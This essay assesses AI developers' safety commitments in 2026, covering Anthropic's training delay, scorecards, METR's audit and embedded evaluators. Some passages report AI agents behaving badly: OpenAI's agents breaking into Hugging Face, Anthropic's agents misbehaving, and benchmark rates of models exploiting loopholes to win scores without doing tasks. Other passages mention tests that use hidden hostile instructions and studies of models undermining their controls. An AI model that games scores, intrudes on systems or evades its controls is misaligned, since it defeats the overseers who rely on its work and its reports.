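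### From the prospectus to the January delay

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model available at the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed six days later, and the new Fable and Mythos versions in November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC. That is a fair account of the essay, in which Amodei said he did not want to halt training or technical progress. But these releases gave customers and rivals little reason to think Anthropic had slowed down.

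The prospectus helps explain the releases. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, and the company told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was part of staying at the frontier. It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". CBS News notes that Anthropic also admitted new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

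In September, Amodei made a general slowdown depend on rivals. In his speech on the day of the listing, he promised, without conditions, to take as long as necessary to be confident that AI systems were safe. He said the money from the sale "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The speech came closer to a promise to slow down alone, but contained no dates or thresholds.

Eleven days later he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that customers can still buy everything already on sale. The delay will hurt Anthropic in 2027, when the new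 model is late, and how much will depend on what rivals have released by then.

Security was probably at least part of the reason for the delay, though one critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling it moral restraint. The company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had postponed the training by more than a month to protect its model weights, and it could face lawsuits if that statement were false. Anthropic postponed the training on its own, so Mowshowitz went a little too far when he took the prospectus to mean that the company would do nothing alone except admit evaluators.

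But better protection for the weights is partly in Anthropic's own interest, since a thief could run its best model without paying to train it. The other changes are less clearly in its interest. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, some of them senior, off model improvement and onto alignment, security and safeguards. That is only about 2% of its staff, but rivals would pay a great deal to hire these people.

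According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and he wrote of "costly delays". It was too early to see the cost, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before, and the previous version nearly ten weeks before that. Until about mid-January, an outsider can't distinguish the pause from an ordinary gap between releases.

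In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks that all this is far too little. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Häggström supposes that after six more generations of Claude the company will no longer be able to stop its AI. The waits would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than a quarter of a year. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" that he said in September would make a real difference. Six generations is a guess, but the ratio between the two waits doesn't depend on it.

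Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what others do. Amodei would reply that he isn't on such a course and that somebody worse would take the lead. Investors seemed untroubled by the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. He also notes that Amodei describes the new measures as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them.

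### Computing power and the people who left

How a developer divides its resources can also show what it values. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. Safety's 6% share of research computing in one week of July is hard to reconcile with that claim, though efforts include people as well as computers. The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that safety received 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending.

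A rough calculation shows what a larger share might cost. Anthropic spent more than $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving customers. If research used all the rest, at least $4.9 billion, and the week in July was typical, the 6% used for safety cost about $300 million. Doubling that spending to buy more computing power would have cost another $300 million, or less than 2% of the company's revenue in those six months. Anthropic could have paid this without its rivals' agreement, so competition is a poor excuse for so small a share. Money may not have been the obstacle, because computers were scarce and good safety experiments may be even scarcer.

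In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 shows that the destination has the same problem. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in Anthropic vested. People who give up money to criticise their employer are probably sincere, and they know more than most outsiders. They can still be wrong, and thousands of colleagues with similar knowledge stayed, though their shares gave them a financial reason to. Coxon objected partly to building such systems at all, and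 building them more carefully would not have answered that objection.

His resignation may still have had an effect, since WPXI presents Amodei's essay as a response to it. If that is right, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators at least partly because of pressure from its own staff, whom it can't easily replace.

### When companies hold back

The table shows who was ahead when each company held back, who would have suffered if it had not, and what the company gave up.

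| Decision | Company's position | Who would have borne the harm | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos restriction | Ahead | Mainly outsiders | Nine weeks of general sales, and some sales since |
| Refusal of Pentagon terms | First on classified networks | Outsiders | Up to $200 million, with much more at risk |
| OpenAI's training pauses | At or near the front | OpenAI and outsiders | Weeks of training |
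| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | At or near the front | OpenAI, its customers and outsiders | Sales of one version |
| Muse delay | Behind | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's January delay | At or near the front | Anthropic and outsiders | At least six weeks on the next model |

Companies appear to hold back when they lead, partly because only a leader has a model to withhold that is more capable than anything its rivals have released. It would be more informative to see what a leader does after a rival catches up. The closest evidence comes from the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's models were relatively weak. Anthropic paused some training that summer, as OpenAI did, but only after its own agents had misbehaved, and it kept releasing models.

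Potential harm to the company explains OpenAI's decisions well and Anthropic's January delay in part, but it explains the Pentagon dispute poorly. In that dispute, Anthropic accepted a serious and foreseeable risk to its business for the sake of people who would never be its customers, so the claim that profit comes first "every time" is too strong.

The restraint has always been limited, however. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon's business, and the delays to training and general release have mostly lasted weeks. Of the recorded decisions, only holding back the first Claude in 2022 gave a rival the market, and Amodei could not have known then how much Anthropic would lose. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as ready to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". By January,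 he will have a better idea of what Anthropic stands to lose by waiting, and Google or OpenAI may have a better product to sell.

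## How to judge a claim of responsible conduct

Dario Amodei hasn't said how much safety progress he would need to see to end Anthropic's delay in January, so an outsider couldn't tell whether he had broken his word by ending it on time or by extending it. Many promises in this field have the same defect, which has little to do with whether the people making them are honest.

By 2020, AI developers had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anybody followed them. Miles Brundage, who had worked with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield on cooperation between developers, addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), with dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and research institutes. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough that evidence could disprove them, and described ten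 ways to produce the evidence. These included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, a shared record of accidents, and exact measurement of the computing power a project uses.

Later researchers worked out what an audit might involve. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues asked how an outsider could establish whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and others, sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks that would expose a developer trying to deceive the auditors.

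This approach suggests six questions to put to any claim of responsible conduct:

1. Is the claim specific enough to fail?
2. What does keeping it cost?
3. Who outside the company can check it?
4. Who can enforce it?
5. Who can change it, and with how much notice?
6. Does the company do better than comparable rivals?

A simple way to test whether a promise is specific enough to judge is to write down in advance what would break it. A sponsored link in Claude would break Anthropic's promise about advertising, but it's hard to name anything that would break a promise to put humanity first. Critics should give a company some credit for making a specific promise, even if it later breaks it, because they can't show that a company has broken a vague one. Without that credit, developers are safest making only vague promises.

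Some claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone can open Claude and look for ads, but only people with access to an unreleased model can tell whether such a model has crossed a danger threshold. Going public may help a little. In an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis predicts "a lot more information" from Anthropic as a public company, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust.

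Judging a claim also means asking whether anyone can enforce it, because finding a breach does not correct it. A customer can sue over a broken contract, and a regulator can act on a broken privacy policy. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but a court can compel a company to hand over evidence that no blogger or journalist could get.

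Advance notice of a change matters most to people who can act on it. A bank that learns in March that its terms will get worse in June can move to another developer. But if a developer weakens its protection against cyberattacks, notice doesn't help the patients of a hospital that criticises the change and gets hacked anyway. For promises that protect outsiders, being hard to change therefore matters more than notice.

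Comparing a company with its rivals helps to separate its choices from its circumstances. OpenAI asks Europeans for consent before personalising ads but doesn't ask Americans, so the practice reflects European law more than OpenAI's own choice. The rivals also have to be comparable, since a company in fifth place may never have had a leading model to hold back.

### How much a costly act shows

The second question is about cost, because observers learn very little from an act that costs nothing. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that employers could use degrees to identify able people, even if the degrees taught nothing useful, provided that able people found them easier to get. Similarly, an AI company's act is a costly signal if an insincere firm would find it too expensive to imitate. The difference in cost between sincere and insincere firms matters more than the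 total. A $100 million advertising campaign about safety is a poor signal because it costs an insincere firm no more than a sincere one.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be opportunistic as sincere. She can picture 200 companies, 100 of each kind. If 80 of the sincere ones and 60 of the opportunists would publish a safety framework, then 140 companies publish one and 80 of them are sincere:

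80/(80 + 60) ≈ 57%.

Publishing the framework has moved her only from 50% to 57%. Now take something harder, such as letting outsiders publish an unwelcome finding just before a share sale. If 60 sincere companies and 10 opportunists would do that, her confidence rises much further:

60/(60 + 10) ≈ 86%.

The percentages are invented, and disputes over any real act are mostly about what they should be. Someone who thinks nearly half of opportunistic companies would also have disclosed the finding, because hiding it looked worse, will learn far less from the disclosure. The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An observer who gave the company only a 10% chance of being sincere would move to 40% after the second act, so two reasonable people can see the same evidence and still disagree.

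Of the 200 companies, 20 sincere ones and 40 opportunists don't publish a framework, so a company without one has a 33% chance of being sincere. Among the 130 companies that skip the harder act, 40 are sincere, or 31%. Failing to publish a framework therefore counts against a company almost as heavily as skipping the harder act, although publishing one earns little credit. It seems right to treat xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report this way.

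Easy acts can add up as evidence only if they are independent. Five independent acts, each as informative as the framework, would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 81%. In practice, a company that wants to reassure investors has the same reason to do all five, so the fifth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

Even strong evidence that a company is sincere is weaker evidence about what it will do later. Suppose a sincere company has a 50% chance of keeping a promise that would make it lose the lead, and an opportunistic one has a 5% chance. Before seeing any evidence, the observer should put the chance that the company will keep the promise at about 28%. After the harder act, which makes her 86% sure that the company is sincere, that chance rises only to 44%. People who know and trust Anthropic's founders may well be right about them, but could still be wrong about what the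 company will do in 2028.

### What the scorecards measure

Several organisations have tried to compare developers systematically. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute gathered evidence on nine developers from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, and the institute averaged the grades.

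SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores only the safety frameworks, judging how well each company identifies and manages risks on paper. In 2025 it rated no company's risk management better than "weak", though it has since updated its ratings.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 35% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
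| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 22% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 18% |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− in the index, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Letter grades make some differences look larger than they are and others smaller. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, although their scores are 0.27 points apart. OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02, and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. Every company got its lowest grade, or tied its lowest, for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade in that category was a D+ according to the index's table, but a C− according to the accompanying text.

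The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere produce, measures only how much a developer discloses about matters such as its training data and how people use its models. The latest edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Stanford University (2025) notes that the researchers also changed the criteria, which may explain part of the fall. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. IBM is not building the most capable models, and a developer could in principle score 100 while building a dangerous model if it documented that model thoroughly.

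These scorecards answer the sixth question better than any single critic can, and they make it harder for a company to advertise its best practice while keeping quiet about the rest. But they are less independent of one another than they look. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, though its own panel did the grading. Their agreement in ranking Anthropic's framework first is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. The institute also has its own views, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which the institute organised.

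Their greatest weakness is that they mostly grade documents. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic's classifiers against biological and chemical misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company disclosed it in August 2026, and a grader reading its published policies during that time would have given it credit for the protection. The grades also miss recent events. The institute ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment using evidence collected up to 3 June, so the ranking doesn't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

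Models can be tested directly instead. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests them on 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

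So a Google model did worse than one from xAI, a company the Future of Life Institute had given a failing grade. On another test, which hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. A single grade for Google would hide both results. Direct tests also have limits. They show how a released model behaves under test, not whether its developer rushed it, lobbied against a law or ignored a warning from its own staff. Somebody has to examine the company from the inside to find that out.

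### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the fullest outside check of a frontier developer so far. Its researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. According to a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, internal surveys, and around 15 interviews.

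METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The public case for the estimate rests mainly on test scores, which Anthropic combines into a single index, though METR also drew on the interviews and other data.

METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before. Assuming the same 80% share, AI would have added only about a quarter of the old pace at the bottom of METR's range and 1.6 times the old pace at the top. The evidence doesn't rule out either case, and the difference matters a lot to anyone worried about losing control of AI research.

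METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In a Slack poll, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Someone with access only to public documents could not have done this work. METR needed Anthropic's own figures to rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It also compared the public and private versions of the company's August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as ETV Bharat reports. Mowshowitz points out that somebody looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, but the unreleased models make that very difficult.

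But Anthropic controlled much of what METR saw and nearly everything it could show. METR called the information it received "relatively narrow", and the company turned down a few of its requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything, and it removed most of the best evidence from a report of about 100 pages. METR could say that material was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it, but not what the material was.

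Readers can therefore follow the calculation from the index, but they can't check why the pace increased or whether it will go on increasing. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times as it received more data, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. Whether the pace will keep increasing is the most important question for the next year, and the public has little besides METR's judgment to answer it.

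There are good reasons to trust that judgment. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they have let it use their models free of charge. Earlier in the year, it had said publicly that the case about automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report did not "adequately" support the conclusion. But METR can do this work only while developers grant it access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

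Anthropic says it redacted the evidence because publishing it would help rivals go faster. That may be a good reason, but nobody can tell whether it applies to every redaction without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would at least let elected officials read it without giving it to OpenAI.

METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving but did not set out to test whether its safeguards would work at that speed. Even an unredacted report would therefore have left much of the company's claim to be responsible unexamined.

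### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

The November investigation was separate from Amodei's promise of 12 September to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic has started to keep that promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that a team from METR has begun to receive "employee-like access".

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. These terms are better than the ones METR had for its November report.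 Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

The other evaluators have much less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical part of the Risk Reports, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Someone who reads that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" should ask which tier those evaluators are in.

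Anthropic also works with Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It conceded that there was no agreement yet on what evaluators should see or who should pay them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but Faculty's managers might find it harder to be blunt with such a large customer.

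OpenAI has moved more slowly. Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered.

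Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is frank about the restrictions and says that the access is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a few models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are probably the ones outsiders most need to know about.

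The arrangement still has strengths. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which has the power to halt a release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls. Apollo can also explain publicly what limited its work.

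Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord instead. He is right on both counts. In early December 2026, Anthropic's commitment was in force for one evaluator, while OpenAI's, as Altman stated it, was not yet in force, although Transluce expects broader access in 2027. No evaluator at either company can stop a release.

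### Three commitments put to the test

The six questions are most useful when the answers support different conclusions, as they do for three of Anthropic's commitments: the pause pledge it dropped in February 2026, its policy of training on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to choose directors.

| Question | Pause pledge | Opt-out privacy policy | Trust's board seats |
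|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to fail? | Partly, because of the exception for rivals | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of keeping it | Possibly the lead in the race | Low, since many people keep a default | Low until there is a dispute |
| Who can check? | People with access to Anthropic's tests | Users can see the switch but not the training | Anyone can see who the directors are, but not what they argue about |
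| Who can enforce? | Nobody outside | The Federal Trade Commission | Delaware's courts |
| Who can change it? | Anthropic | Anthropic, after giving notice | The founders, probably with other shareholders' help |
| Better than rivals? | Yes, on paper | Much the same | Better than Google and Meta; OpenAI's foundation has more power on paper |

Someone who had asked these questions about the pause pledge in 2025 would have noticed that keeping it might hurt Anthropic more than keeping any of its other promises, and that the company alone decided whether the conditions applied and whether to keep the policy at all. She couldn't have predicted the rewrite from this, but it would have given her good reason not to plan her career around the pledge. California's SB 53 would not have reassured her much, since Anthropic met its requirements with a separate compliance document and kept the Responsible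 Scaling Policy voluntary.

The rule that replaced the pledge does worse on the first question, because Anthropic judges whether it has a clear lead and whether the risk of catastrophe is significant. That will make it very hard to show that the company has broken the rule, which protects Anthropic but makes the rule less useful to everyone else.

The privacy policy does well on specificity and enforcement. If Anthropic trained on the new chats of a user who had switched training off, it would clearly have broken its promise, and the government could act. A suspicious user could try a crude test by typing a unique invented sentence into her chats with the switch off and seeing whether a later Claude can complete it. If it can, she has caught the company breaking its promise, but she learns little if it can't, because models don't memorise most of their training data. However, the policy requires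 little of Anthropic, and the six questions test only whether people can rely on a promise, not how much it is worth.

The trust's board seats are the hardest of the three for Anthropic to take back, and a shareholder could go to court if the company ignored them. But they only guarantee who chooses some of the directors, not how those directors will vote, and outsiders can learn almost nothing about that from the record so far. Anthropic could publish how often the trustees have asked for an outside review of a Risk Report, or refused to approve one, without revealing any trade secrets.
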